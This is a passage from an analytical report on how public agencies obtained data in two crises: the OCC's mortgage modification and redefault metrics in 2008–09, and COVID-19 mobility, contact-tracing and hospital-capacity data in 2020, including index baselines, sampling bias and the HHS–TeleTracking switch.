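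HousingWire also noticed that HOPE NOW put modifications at 49 percent of subprime workouts in March, while the OCC had found more than four payment plans for every modification. But the OCC's ratio covered loans of all kinds and again described the actions in place at the end of the month. Among new subprime actions at the nine banks in March, 28 percent were modifications. At the thirteen servicers reporting to the states, modifications made up two-thirds of the efforts begun in January to keep borrowers in their homes. Servicers differed widely, and a national figure of 49 percent is believable.

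### HOPE NOW's reply and the OCC's caveats

Faith Schwartz, HOPE NOW's executive director, replied in June that the OCC's data covered nine banks while her alliance's covered many more servicers. HOPE NOW's fuller defence of 2 July appears in National Mortgage Professional's *Joseph Murin tapped to lead Ginnie Mae* (2008). HOPE NOW collected data from 22 companies with about 38 million loans and extrapolated the results to the whole industry. By the joint report's figures, those loans were about two-thirds of the market, so roughly a third of HOPE NOW's total was an estimate for companies that had reported nothing.

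HOPE NOW also described its workouts as foreclosures prevented, but its data could not show that they were. HousingWire's *HOPE NOW on Pace For Record; So, Too, Are Foreclosures* (2008) pointed out that the alliance did not report how many repayment plans failed. HousingWire also calculated from HOPE NOW's figures that workouts per foreclosure fell from 3.13 in the last quarter of 2007 to 2.12 in the second quarter of 2008, based on data up to May.

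In a conciliatory statement that the OCC (2008) issued the same day, Dugan said that HOPE NOW's reports still provided valuable information. He attributed the different results to differences in the loans covered and in some key definitions, and said that the OCC, the OTS and HOPE NOW were working on common definitions. The OCC had publicly supported the alliance's data collection in March, and the two had adjusted their definitions together before the order went out, so his statement was less of a reversal than it seemed.

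The OCC also disclosed flaws in its data. About 20 percent of the loans had no credit score, often because a bank had bought them along with a database that its own computers could not easily read. The OCC classified these loans as "other". The banks had supplied the figures for October to February as best they could, and some fields were missing. Six months was also too short to separate a trend from the usual seasonal swings. In its September report, the OCC corrected some of the earlier figures. By then the data covered fourteen institutions, and about 15 percent of the loans had no score.

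Howard Glaser, a housing consultant, told American Banker in June that nobody would trust the voluntary numbers any more. But no other source had comparable national totals for workouts, and even critics of the industry's data kept using HOPE NOW's. In a March 2009 report, the Congressional Oversight Panel complained about unverifiable data but took its count of new foreclosures in 2008 from HOPE NOW.

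### Loans and officials outside the order

The OCC could give orders only to national banks. The OTS began requiring similar reports from the savings institutions it supervised, which brought the joint coverage to 34.7 million loans. Neither collection covered independent mortgage companies, which serviced many of the subprime loans. The published reports also left out second mortgages, as did the data behind the Federal Reserve's 2005 presentation. The OCC planned to have banks report on home-equity loans from the end of June 2008.

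The OCC relied on private companies to handle the data. Banks could comply with the order by having HOPE NOW's data company send in their records, so the OCC might receive data meant to improve on the industry's figures through the industry's own channel. An outside vendor combined, checked and stored the records and produced the reports. By early 2009 the OCC and OTS were using the expanded McDash service.

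The agencies depended less on the vendor than a subscriber would have. They owned and controlled the data, and the vendor and the banks checked the records against financial reports that the banks already had to file. If the vendor had failed or raised its price, the OCC would have lost time and computer systems, but it could still have ordered the banks to send the records somewhere else. The Federal Reserve's later monthly collection from large banks, the Y-14M, used the same kind of supervisory power.

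State officials also wanted the banks' data. When the working group first approached the large subprime servicers, some national banks refused to take part, and two of them cited advice from the OCC. The group published its first report on 7 February 2008, the day the OCC met the nine banks, and asked the OCC to encourage them to cooperate. Three weeks later, the OCC (2008) announced in a news release that state agencies would be able to get measures of subprime lending through HOPE NOW, so states would depend on an industry alliance for figures that a federal agency was ordering banks to produce.

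In April the State Foreclosure Prevention Working Group asked the OCC to publish totals from the banks' data, and the June report did so. Dugan also offered to share definitions and methods with the states. But the states never got a combined collection, which was a loss because the two sets of data complemented each other. The OCC's banks serviced 25 percent of subprime mortgages, and the thirteen servicers reporting to the states serviced about 57 percent. If the two groups hardly overlapped, together they covered around four-fifths of the subprime market.

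The states tried again in February 2009. MPA's *States Urge OCC and OTS to Push for Affordable Mortgage Modifications* describes a letter in which twelve attorneys general and three state bank regulators offered to write a joint report and complained of "regulatory turf battles". The two federal agencies' refusal to work with the states is hard to excuse, because both sides were public bodies that already had the data and the OCC had by then spent a year calling for common standards.

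### One set of redefault figures, two conclusions

For its report on the third quarter of 2008, the OCC asked servicers for the first time how many borrowers fell behind again after a loan modification. Dugan (2008) gave preliminary figures at an OTS housing forum on 8 December. *Agencies Release Joint Mortgage Metrics Report For the Third Quarter of 2008* (OCC and OTS, 2008) gave the final figures two weeks later. Of the loans that servicers modified in the first quarter, over 37 percent were at least 30 days late after three months and over 55 percent after six.

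Dugan and John Reich, the OTS director, disagreed about what these figures meant. Reich took them as proof that modifications could not work, while Dugan offered several possible explanations. Servicers might not have cut the payments enough, borrowers might have run up credit-card debt, or the original loans might have been so bad that no reduction in payments would have saved them. If the payments were still too high, the government should press servicers for deeper cuts. If the loans were hopeless, modifying them would only delay foreclosure. Dugan said the OCC did not yet know which explanation was right.

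Sheila Bair, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and favoured modifications, disputed the figures. According to American Banker's *Bair Disputes OCC's Redefault Data on Mods*, she objected to counting borrowers as redefaulters when they were only 30 days late, since many of them catch up. She also pointed out that the report counted any change in a loan's terms as a modification, including short-term fixes that left borrowers with payments they could not afford. Dugan had a good answer to the first objection, which was that even on the stricter 60-day measure, redefaults had reached nearly 37 percent after six months and were still rising. He had no answer to the second, but said it would be examined in the next round of data collection.

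In their February letter, the states said their servicers had reported a redefault rate of 25.8 percent, against 55 percent for the federally supervised institutions over the same period. The states argued that subprime specialists had learned to cut payments and debts more aggressively. That may well be true, but the two data collections used different methods and covered different loans, and nobody had combined the records to check. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Concern About the Misleading Implications of the OTS/OCC Mortgage Metrics Report* objected that the modifications in question dated from early 2008, before the more systematic relief programmes had started.

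The report for the fourth quarter, from OCC and OTS (2009), finally sorted modified loans by what had happened to the monthly payment. American Banker's *Lower Payments Key to Avoiding Defaults* gives the results after six months:

| Effect of the modification on the monthly payment | Share of borrowers in default again |
|---|---|
| Lower | 22.7 percent |
| Unchanged | 50.6 percent |
| Higher | 45.8 percent |

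About 32 percent of modifications had raised the payment and another 27 percent had left it largely unchanged. Most of the modifications behind the alarming December figures had therefore probably given borrowers no monthly relief, and Reich's conclusion did not follow. Servicers chose which borrowers got lower payments and may have picked the more promising ones, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. Oddly, borrowers whose payments rose also did slightly better than those whose payments stayed the same. Dugan thought that falling house prices explained some of the remaining defaults, since people who owe more than their home is worth may stop paying even when they can afford to pay. Still, the 28-point gap between borrowers with lower payments and those with unchanged payments is too large to dismiss.

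The Panel claimed that the regulators had expanded their data collection only after its own request for information in February 2009. That seems a little unfair to Dugan, who had said in December that the OCC was already questioning servicers in detail about the causes. Because the OCC could order banks to report, it was able to add a question and publish the answer within about four months, whereas an agency using purchased records would have had to wait for the vendor to collect the information. During those four months, though, some lawmakers cited the December figures as a reason to oppose modifications and the new administration's housing plan.

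## Accepting mobility data on the companies' terms

The OCC could tell nine banks what to report and how to define it. In spring 2020 most health agencies had no such power over phone companies, so they took what the companies offered. Google published its first mobility figures on 2 April 2020, three weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and Apple followed on 14 April. The figures were free and arrived much faster than the banks' loan records had. But the companies decided what to count and who could see the results, and they could stop providing the data at any time.

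### What each company released

Google's data came from people who had turned on Location History, which is off by default. According to Google's *Mobility Report CSV Documentation*, the company published changes in visits to shops, parks, transit stations and workplaces, and in time spent at home. Apple counted requests for directions in its Maps app, in 63 countries according to Migration Data Portal's *Apple's COVID-19 mobility trends reports*. Apple's count would have missed commuters who knew the way to work and included people who looked up a route but then stayed at home.

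Facebook used the locations that people shared with its app. SafeGraph, an American data vendor, gathered locations from other companies' apps, such as weather and navigation apps, without disclosing which ones. When the pandemic began, SafeGraph made much of its data free. Telecom operators had records of which masts phones connected to, and these records also covered people without smartphones.

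| Holder | What it counted | Finest detail | Privacy protection | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Visitors to types of place, hours at home | County, daily | Random noise, no counts under 100 | Anyone who accepted its terms |
| Apple | Requests for directions | City, daily | Totals only, no history of a person's movements | Anyone |
| Facebook | Movements of app users | Small map tiles, more than once a day | Totals, with noise in public files | Anyone for some files, approved organisations for the rest |
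| SafeGraph | Phones at individual shops, schools and parks | Single site, hourly | Totals for each site | Researchers, non-profits and governments |
| European operators | Journeys between areas | Municipality, hourly to daily | No small flows | European Commission researchers |

The permitted uses varied too. Google ruled out medical diagnosis and personal travel planning, while Apple (2020) suggested that governments could base new policies on its figures. The European operators allowed only work on COVID-19.

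According to *The Use of Human Mobility Data in Public Health Emergencies* (Balsari, Buckee and colleagues, 2022), Facebook let approved users publish their analysis of its detailed files but not pass the data to anyone else. By 2022 about 550 non-profits and research groups in 70 countries had access. Many officials therefore saw Facebook's data through the COVID-19 Mobility Data Network, a group of academics who analysed the files and sent reports to health agencies. Some agencies set terms of their own. In one large East Coast city, the network's researchers were instructed not to share mobility data with the police.

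Google also had a more detailed file showing flows of people between places. *Examining COVID-19 Forecasting using Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which used this file, notes that it was available only with Google's permission.

### How a mobility index works

Google did not publish numbers of visitors. It published an index, which gives each day's visits as a percentage change from a normal day. Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues (2020), in *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports*, set out the method. For parks in one county, it works like this:

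1. Google counts the users who visited a park in the county that day, and counts each person once.
2. It adds a small random number, positive or negative, to the count. For a county, this number has a standard deviation of about six people.
3. It discards the result if it is below 100, or if the area is smaller than three square kilometres.
4. It finds the baseline for that day of the week. For a Saturday, this is the median of the five Saturdays between 3 January and 6 February 2020.
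5. It divides the day's count by the baseline and publishes the percentage change. If the random noise creates a 5 percent chance or more that the change is wrong by over ten percentage points, Google leaves a gap.

The random number in the second step provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person from published totals. Take two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in whether they include one person's data for one day. A method A is ε-differentially private if, for any set of possible results S,

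Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Google used 0.22 for a county's count of park visitors, so one person's visit could raise the probability of any particular published count by at most 25 percent (e^0.22 ≈ 1.25), which is too little for anyone to tell whether that person was there. The protection for a whole day is weaker, with an ε of up to 1.76, because one person can appear in several counts.

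The noise did little harm to the figures for large counties, where six visitors more or less make no difference. The baseline was a more serious problem. Suppose the parks in a cold county had 820, 950, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,400 visitors on the five Saturdays of the baseline period, a median of 1,000. If the parks had 1,500 visitors on a Saturday in July 2020, the index showed a 50 percent rise. But if they had 3,000 on the same Saturday in July 2019, visits had fallen by half. An official who looked only at the index might think people were breaking the rules by crowding into the parks.

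The index combines two effects. Summer normally triples the number of visitors in this county, and the pandemic halved it (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). An analyst could isolate the pandemic's effect by dividing the index by the normal summer increase (1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5). But Google's data contained nothing from 2019, so the analyst would have needed another source for that increase.

Google itself warned on its help pages that the baseline did not account for the seasons, and gave parks as the example. In *Calibrate your region*, a checklist for users, it asked whether the region had had a cold winter and suggested checking the data against road tolls or parking meters.

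The distortion was large. Rice and Pan's *Using Google's Mobility Data to understand park visitation during the COVID-19 pandemic* examined 97 counties in the western United States from April to June 2020, where park visits appeared to have risen by an average of 20.2 percent. Rice and Pan tested whether the change in each county could be predicted by factors including COVID-19 cases, the length of stay-at-home orders and how far people lived from a park. Only latitude and elevation were statistically significant, though the length of stay-at-home orders came close. The increase was 3.3 percentage points larger for each extra degree of latitude, as one would expect if the index were mostly recording the end of winter.

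Studies with a better baseline found the opposite trend. *Use of smartphone mobility data to analyze city park visits* (Jay, Heykoop and colleagues, 2022) used phone data going back to January 2018 for 11,890 parks in the fifty largest American cities. Visits from March to November 2020 were 36 percent lower than earlier levels and trends implied. The two studies cover different parks and months, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference in their results. Still, *COVID-19 and visitation to Central Park, New York City* shows how much a January baseline can hide. Visits to the park peaked in late June and July in 2019, but in 2020 they collapsed in March and did not return to the previous year's level until late November.

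Apple used a cruder baseline, a single day. Rearc's *COVID-19 Apple Mobility Trends Reports*, a repackaged copy of the data, gives the date as Monday 13 January 2020. Apple acknowledged in its notes that requests had since risen in many places, "consistent with normal, seasonal usage", and told users to adjust for the day of the week.

### The European Commission's letter to phone operators

On 8 April 2020 the European Commission asked Europe's mobile operators for their data. *On the use of data from multiple mobile network operators in Europe* (Vespe, Iacus and colleagues, 2021) describes what followed from the perspective of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which received the files. The operators provided the data free of charge after the two sides exchanged letters and agreed a Letter of Intent, which allowed the Commission to use the data to study how the virus spread, measure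 the effect of lockdowns, improve epidemic models and estimate economic costs.

The operators sent only anonymous totals of journeys between areas. The Centre checked samples to make sure nobody could easily identify individuals, kept the files on a secure platform and limited how long it would hold them. It also restricted access to the figures it derived from the files, and it consulted the operators and their trade association before publishing anything. This consultation gave the companies some influence over what the public learned and when.

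Within a few months, 17 operators covering 22 member states and Norway were sending files every day. The data were a few days old on average and mostly went back to February. The Commission announced the first results on 15 July, 98 days after its request and after most of Europe had lifted its first lockdowns. The OCC, which had ordered banks to provide data, had taken about as long, 103 days from its formal letter to its first report, but the operators' data were much fresher than the banks'.

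The OCC had also imposed its own definitions, but the Commission was in a hurry and was not paying, so it took whatever data each operator already produced. Most of the operators that Vespe and colleagues describe recorded a journey once a phone had stayed in a new area for a minimum time, which ranged from 15 to 60 minutes. A few instead compared where a phone had spent most of one period, such as eight hours, with where it had spent most of the previous one.

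If someone drove to the next town, shopped for 40 minutes and went home, an operator with a 15-minute minimum stay would record the trip, but one with a 60-minute minimum would miss it, and so would one that used eight-hour periods. Operators also drew their areas differently, and only some scaled up their counts to represent the whole population.

To compare countries, the Centre had to group the data into larger areas and look at trends instead of numbers of journeys. It lost some of the local detail that had made operators' data more attractive than Google's. Vespe and colleagues consider a common standard, agreed in advance, the top priority for any future attempt.

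The most original product was a map of areas within which people travelled a lot. In Austria, infections in March and April 2020 seemed to follow these areas more closely than district borders, so a government might have done better to impose restrictions by travel area, though there is little evidence that any did. One of the paper's peer reviewers, who worked for Vodafone and had provided data for the project, asked for more on the project's actual or potential impact.

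### Phone records in 41 countries

A World Bank team tried to get similar data in poorer countries, mostly in Africa, where phone apps miss most of the population. Among the poorest fifth of Africans, 55.3 percent have access to a mobile phone but only 6.6 percent have mobile internet. Operators' call records cover many more of these people than Google's or Facebook's data could.

| Stage | Countries |
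|---|---|
| Team considered seeking data | 41 |
| Team sought data | 37 |
| Operator agreed within seven months | 16 |
| Government also agreed within seven months | 5 |
| Fully operational within a year | 9 |

Delays came mainly from government approval rather than reluctant operators. Approval was the biggest obstacle in almost half of the 37 countries, often because several ministries and regulators had a say or because data protection law was unclear. In almost a fifth of the countries, the team could not agree a contract with the data provider. Some operators that were willing to give data away did not want to pay lawyers to review a long agreement.

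Seven countries had an operator's consent but no working project after a year. In three of them, presidential elections in 2020 had made even aggregated movement data too sensitive. In another three, talks with the government were continuing, and in the seventh the price was too high.

Existing contracts sometimes limited who could use the data. In one African country, an operator was already supporting the health ministry through an outside organisation, but the agreements covered only those parties, so development agencies could not use the data. The parties had apparently not considered onward sharing important when they signed.

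Earlier agreements could also save a lot of time. The team's first success came in a country where an operator had already supplied data to model a cholera outbreak. The team wrote the software and the operator ran it on its own computers, so the operator shared only totals. Laws to compel companies to share such data, as India has considered, would help with unwilling operators but might do less to speed up government clearances.

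### What officials did with the data

*Mobility Data Beyond Facebook & Data Seeking Behaviors* gives the best account of how the data reached officials. CrisisReady, a group based at Harvard University and the relief organisation Direct Relief, interviewed or contacted more than seventy people in research teams and government offices for it. Most used Facebook's data, so the sample is skewed towards that source. CrisisReady did not manage to interview any governors.

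Officials chose between sources quickly and without much testing. The governor of Massachusetts looked at Apple's reports, then told an analyst to focus on Facebook's data because they were more detailed. According to CrisisReady, government teams relied heavily on recommendations from people they trusted. Academics spent longer checking the data, but officials had little time for that during the emergency.

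Several teams then found that Facebook's data did not suit them. Facebook began collecting detailed data for a region only when a partner there joined the programme. British Columbia's data began in May 2020, so its health agency could not compare movement with pre-pandemic levels. Keith Britt, a hospital analyst in Tennessee, gave up on the data for the same reason. Cities that joined at different times also had different baselines, which made comparisons between them unreliable.

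In New Orleans, officials wanted to direct messages to particular neighbourhoods, but too many of Facebook's map tiles were empty. They switched to another supplier, Camber, whose data was broken down by census tract. They also used SafeGraph's counts of visits to plan the reopening of businesses and the distribution of protective equipment. This is one of the clearer cases of mobility data informing a decision, and it happened because the city could use other suppliers.

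Britt told CrisisReady that Tennessee's governor had put the state into lockdown after seeing a small rise in movement in data from Unacast, a location-data company. When Britt asked for the same data, Unacast wanted $1,000 a week, or $52,000 a year, which his employer would not pay. He instead used free data from Google and SafeGraph to tell the hospital's leaders and the mayor of Knoxville how many people had visited particular places. His account of the governor's decision is second-hand, but if it is right, a statewide lockdown depended partly on data that a local hospital could not afford to check.

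Mobility data could show whether people were moving less. In two 2020 studies, CDC researchers used free data and found that movement fell when governments imposed restrictions and rose as states lifted them. This was worth confirming, but it would have surprised few officials.

It is much harder to show that the data led to better decisions. Balsari and colleagues report a strong relationship between movement and infections during the first lockdowns, when nearly everyone stayed at home. The relationship weakened as restrictions became more varied, because how far people travelled was no longer a good guide to how closely they mixed. They also report that police in many parts of the world used simplistic readings of the data to punish people for going out, sometimes violently. The data could not show whether someone was wearing a mask or could afford to miss work.

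The agencies that got the most from the data tended to work closely with experts. Free downloads were much less useful to departments with nobody to interpret them. New York City's health department credited researchers who built tools with its staff and helped them deal with missing data. In British Columbia, some of the researchers held senior posts in the public health agency.

### Who was missing from the samples

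People without smartphones do not appear in app data. In 2019 about 81 percent of Americans had a smartphone, but only 53 percent of those over 65, the group at greatest risk from COVID-19, did. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *Emerging geo-data sources to reveal human mobility dynamics during COVID-19 pandemic* that SafeGraph's panel covered about 45 million devices, roughly a tenth of those in the United States. They describe the panel as highly representative overall, but less so in rural areas and underserved communities.

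SafeGraph had published its own check of how well its data represented the population. It estimated where each phone's owner lived from where the phone spent its nights, assumed that owners resembled their neighbours, and compared the national totals with the census. It concluded that the data were "well-sampled across demographic categories". The assumption about neighbours is weak, since the phone owners in a mixed area could easily be younger or whiter than the people around them. In some neighbourhoods the company counted four times as many devices as residents.

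Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested the data without this assumption in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*. They used North Carolina polling places at the 2018 general election, because official records give an accurate count of the people who voted there in person that day, along with their age and race. They matched 539,607 voters to 558 polling places in SafeGraph's data.

For each polling place, the researchers took the number of phones on election day and subtracted the average for the days before and after, to remove people who were there for other reasons. They divided the result by the number of voters to get the coverage. If SafeGraph had captured everyone equally well, coverage would not have varied with the voters' age or race.

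Coverage was lower where more voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) and where more were not white (−0.11). Because these correlations are weak, Coston and colleagues repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays to check whether something about the buildings had produced them. Neither correlation was as strongly negative on any of those days as on election day.

The counts were also very noisy. Among polling places where SafeGraph detected about 20 extra phones, actual turnout ranged from roughly 300 to 2,300.

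Even a modest bias can matter when an agency uses the data to share out supplies. The researchers divided the polling places into four groups by age and race and compared two ways of allocating resources such as masks. With 1,000 masks to distribute, the results would be:

| Polling places | By SafeGraph's counts | By actual voters |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter | 330 | 250 |
| Younger, less white | 330 | 350 |
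| Older, whiter | 190 | 180 |
| Older, less white | 130 | 210 |

The older, less white places would have received 37 percent too few, although their voters probably faced the highest risk. (The figures in the table do not add up exactly to 1,000 because of rounding.)

The audit covers only one state on one election day, 16 months before the pandemic, and it measures places rather than individuals. The researchers also left out schools, where sports events and holidays made normal traffic hard to estimate. But the results fit what is known about phone ownership, and the CDC, the California governor's office and several large cities were already using SafeGraph's data. As with HUD's disputed foreclosure figures, the check was possible only because a public body had its own count.

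### Apple and Google's rules for contact tracing

Mobility data described crowds, but contact tracing requires information about individuals because health workers need to find the people an infected person has met. Several governments wanted to use phones for this, and Apple and Google's control over phone software gave the two companies much more power than a data supplier normally has.

Apple and Google announced a joint system, later called exposure notification, on 10 April 2020 and released it on 20 May. Phones with the system switched on broadcast random codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and store the codes they receive. A user who tests positive can upload the codes that their phone has sent. Other phones download these codes, compare them with the ones they have stored, and warn their owners if any match. All the matching happens on the phones, so no central list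 shows who met whom.

Only public health authorities could build apps on the system, normally one per country. The apps could not request access to a phone's location. Agencies could adjust how close and how long a contact had to be to trigger a warning, but they could not collect records of those contacts.

An agency that disliked the companies' rules could build its own app, but Apple limited how other apps could use Bluetooth in the background. Britain still built one, which sent contacts to a central database. In a trial on the Isle of Wight, the app detected only about 4 percent of iPhones, and in June 2020 the government abandoned it and adopted the companies' system. France asked Apple to relax its limits, without success, and launched a centralised app anyway. In April 2021 the companies blocked an update to the app for England and Wales because it would have asked infected users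 to upload a list of the places where they had checked in.

The privacy case for the rules is that a central record of everyone's contacts would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that people will not use an app they distrust. Balsari and colleagues describe, for example, public outrage in Singapore when people learnt that law enforcement was receiving data from the government-endorsed tracing app. In Massachusetts, civil rights advocates warned that immigrants and racial minorities were among those most at risk but the least likely to take part. A single set of strict rules also protected people in countries whose governments might have abused a more permissive system.

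The public health case against them is that health workers could not see whom the apps had warned, so they could not phone those people, help them isolate or learn where infections were happening. The lack of data also made it hard to tell whether the apps worked. Balsari and colleagues conclude that almost all digital contact tracing produced no demonstrable health benefits, though researchers at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute later estimated that the app for England and Wales had prevented roughly 280,000 to 600,000 cases by the end of 2020.

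That estimate suggests the strict design could still be useful where enough people installed the app. The companies may well have struck a better balance than some governments would have. But British ministers, who answered to voters, had chosen a different design, and the two companies could overrule them because they controlled what an app could do on a phone.

### How the free data ended

Apple stopped updating its mobility data on 14 April 2022, exactly two years after launch. Evans (2022) writes in *2 years later, Apple has closed its useful COVID-19 service* that Apple made no announcement. Google had promised to continue its reports for as long as health officials found them useful in fighting the virus. It stopped on 15 October 2022, and the notice on its help pages gives the date but no reason. Both companies had provided the data free for at least two years, and Google's *Community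 Mobility Reports* page still offers the old figures.

Facebook's data declined because new versions of phone operating systems began asking users almost weekly whether they still wanted to share their location history. More and more of them stopped, and the detailed data became too sparse. Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, planned to switch to a different kind of location data by 31 May 2022, with map tiles no smaller than 2.4 kilometres and updates at most once a day. According to Balsari and colleagues, the change affected about ten of the programme's 35 datasets, including those that relief agencies used most in a crisis. A health department that relied on Facebook therefore also depended on decisions by the makers of phone software, with whom it had no agreement.

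Early in the pandemic, the CDC received free data from SafeGraph and another vendor, Cuebiq. In 2021 it signed contracts to buy data from both. The Week's *The CDC reportedly monitored the location data of millions of phones* gives the price of a year's access to SafeGraph's data as $420,000, not far above the roughly $300,000 that HUD reportedly paid for mortgage data.

Joseph Cox obtained CDC documents and reported for Vice, in *CDC Tracked Millions of Phones*, that the agency cited COVID-19 as a reason to buy access quickly but intended to use the data for its general work as well. According to Cox, the CDC planned to study compliance with curfews, visits to schools and churches, and the effect of policy in the Navajo Nation. Senator Ron Johnson demanded an explanation of the purchase and of any other tracking, according to *Sen. Johnson Asks CDC Why It Bought Location Data* (2022), a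 notice from the privacy group EPIC. EPIC also pointed out that Google had already banned SafeGraph from its app store.

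## Hiring a company to collect hospital data

Google and Apple had datasets ready to offer in spring 2020, but somebody had to gather bed counts from thousands of American hospitals every day. The CDC began collecting them in March through a reporting network it already ran. Its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), then hired a company to collect the same data, and in July HHS told hospitals to stop sending the figures to the CDC. The new system produced unreliable numbers for months, but it later became one of the better sources on the American epidemic.

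### The CDC's own network

Hospitals have used the CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network since 2005 to report infections that patients pick up during treatment. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires these reports from the hospitals it pays, so most hospitals knew the system well. On 27 March 2020 the CDC added a COVID-19 form with 13 questions about beds, ventilators and patients. Two days later Vice President Mike Pence asked hospitals to fill it in, but no federal rule required them to.

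Sapiano, Dudeck and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) on US Hospitals and Patients*, count 6,256 hospitals in the network. By mid-July, 73 percent of them had reported COVID-19 data at least once, but only 54 percent reported on most days in June and early July.

The CDC's statisticians estimated what was missing. They took the hospitals that had reported on at least five of the surrounding seven days and filled in those hospitals' few missing days. Then they weighted each hospital to stand for others of similar size and type in its state. Suppose a state has 10 large hospitals, of which 8 report 1,600 COVID-19 patients between them, and 40 small ones, of which 20 report 100 patients. The estimate for the state is

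(1,600 × 10/8) + (100 × 40/20) = 2,200 patients

although the hospitals reported only 1,700. The method works if the hospitals that do not report resemble the ones that do.

The national estimates were fairly precise. The estimate for 10 July was 62,880 COVID-19 patients in hospital, with a margin of error of 5 percent. Estimates for individual states could be much rougher. When New York had more patients than any other state, the CDC estimated that it had 15,517, with a margin of error of 28 percent. That is a wide margin for officials dividing a scarce drug among the states.

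State and local health departments could see their own hospitals' reports immediately. *Hospital capacities and shortages of healthcare resources among US hospitals* (Wu, Soe and colleagues, 2021) adds that the CDC sent daily summaries to HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and that federal planners used the figures on masks and gowns to direct supplies.

### TeleTracking and HHS Protect

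On 6 April, ten days after the CDC's form went live, HHS gave a six-month contract to TeleTracking Technologies, a health-data company in Pittsburgh. Senate Democrats' *Schumer, Murray Demand Answers On Trump Admin's Unexplained $10 Million Contract* (2020) gives the price as $10.2 million, or about $1,600 per hospital. The CDC later paid SafeGraph far less for a year of phone-location data, but SafeGraph was selling a product it already had.

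Hospitals could use TeleTracking from 10 April, according to GAO's *HHS's Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021). On the same day, HHS launched HHS Protect, a platform that stored the hospital figures and combined them with other pandemic data, eventually from more than 200 datasets. Hospitals could now report in five ways: through TeleTracking, through the CDC's network, through their state or state hospital association, through their software supplier, or by publishing the figures on their own websites. For three months, TeleTracking and the CDC both asked hospitals for much the same information.

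According to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, the CDC had a prototype of the platform but was struggling to give secure accounts to outsiders such as the White House Coronavirus Task Force. The CDC gave the prototype to HHS's chief information officer, Jose Arrieta, whose team had a working system five days later.

Arrieta's team combined eight commercial software products. One came from Palantir, which is known for its work with American intelligence agencies and also supplied software to England's health service during the pandemic. HHS bought Palantir's software for $24.9 million without competition, citing the emergency. The CDC had used Palantir's software in the prototype and in an earlier system for tracking outbreaks. Officials used Palantir's software to combine and analyse the data, while TeleTracking dealt with the hospitals. Arrieta's office managed the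 platform.

| Period in 2020 | Who collected the figures | Who processed them | Who could see individual hospitals' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March to 9 April | CDC | CDC | Federal agencies, and states for their own hospitals |
| 10 April to 14 July | CDC, TeleTracking, states and a few others | CDC and HHS | As before for the CDC's data, approved users for HHS Protect |
| From 15 July | TeleTracking and approved states | HHS, partly with Palantir's software | Approved users of HHS Protect, and the public from December |

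### The July order

On 10 July, HHS told hospitals that from 15 July they should report only through TeleTracking or a state that HHS had approved.

Michael Caputo, an HHS spokesman, said that only 85 percent of hospitals were reporting to the CDC and that the president's response required 100 percent.

The other was speed. HHS was distributing remdesivir, one of the few drugs that had shown promise against severe COVID-19, and wanted to know how much of it hospitals had. The White House task force told the CDC to add questions about remdesivir within four days. The CDC replied that it needed longer to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which usually requires agencies to take steps such as seeking public comment before they question more than ten members of the public. TeleTracking could add the questions within days.

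HHS did not invite comments on the burden of its new system until September, when hospitals had been using it for months. Part of TeleTracking's advantage may therefore have come from HHS asking the questions before doing the paperwork. It is also unclear how much the new questions mattered for sharing out the drug. HHS's final formula divided it among the states in proportion to their numbers of hospitalised COVID-19 patients over seven days, and the CDC's form already asked for the number of patients.

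CDC Director Robert Redfield testified on 31 July that the agency had played no part in the decision and that he learnt of it afterwards, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2020).

Hospitals complained mostly about the timing. Some had two days' notice, and many had built their own systems to feed the CDC's form. The new form was also longer. ProPublica's *How Many People in the US Are Hospitalized With COVID-19* quotes the Massachusetts hospital association on the administrative burden and "questionable usefulness" of some of the data. Hospitals had little choice, because HHS warned in its guidance that failing to report could affect their state's supply of remdesivir.

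State officials' more serious objection was that the new system did not give them immediate access to their own hospitals' reports, as the CDC's network had. *States Raise Concerns about Moving Critical COVID-19 Reporting Data*, from NASHP, an association of state health officials, lists Massachusetts and Idaho among the states that expected to lose information they used for planning. By the end of July, 22 state attorneys general had asked HHS to reverse the order.

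Researchers and journalists worried about losing all access to the figures. ProPublica's *Out of View* reported that the CDC's public hospital data disappeared from its website in July and came back after an outcry. In an open letter, the National Coalition Against Censorship (2020) warned that outsiders would find it harder to evaluate the government's recommendations.

HHS officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the platform recorded what each user did and blocked access to datasets the user had no permission to see. Some companies had supplied data on condition that HHS use it only for the emergency and not reveal it to competitors. But those conditions do not explain why states lost the direct access to their own hospitals' reports that the CDC had been able to provide.

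### What the switch did to the data

HHS first promised to update its public figures several times a day, then once a day. NPR's *COVID-19 hospital data system that bypasses CDC plagued by delays, inaccuracies* reported that, at the end of July, HHS had last updated its estimates of occupied beds in each state on 21 July, and a national table and a map on 23 July. An HHS spokesperson then said the estimates would be updated weekly, whereas the CDC had produced its own three times a week. Infections were rising across much of the country at the time.

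The raw figures were also strange. On 14 July, the last day of the CDC's collection, Arizona had an estimated 3,205 COVID-19 patients, who filled 24 percent of its hospital beds. HHS's first comparable figures showed 82 fewer patients filling 42 percent of the beds. A simple division shows what must have gone wrong:

- CDC: 3,205 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 13,400 beds
- HHS: 3,123 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 7,400 beds

Either Arizona's new figures left out many hospital beds or one of the percentages measured something else, because the state had not closed 6,000 beds in a few days. Rhode Island's hospitals appeared to be more than 100 percent full, although the state had few COVID-19 patients. A CDC official told the Center for Public Integrity that some hospitals' entries showed a negative number of patients.

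HHS could at least point to a higher share of hospitals reporting, though the published shares are hard to compare.

| Date | Measure | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
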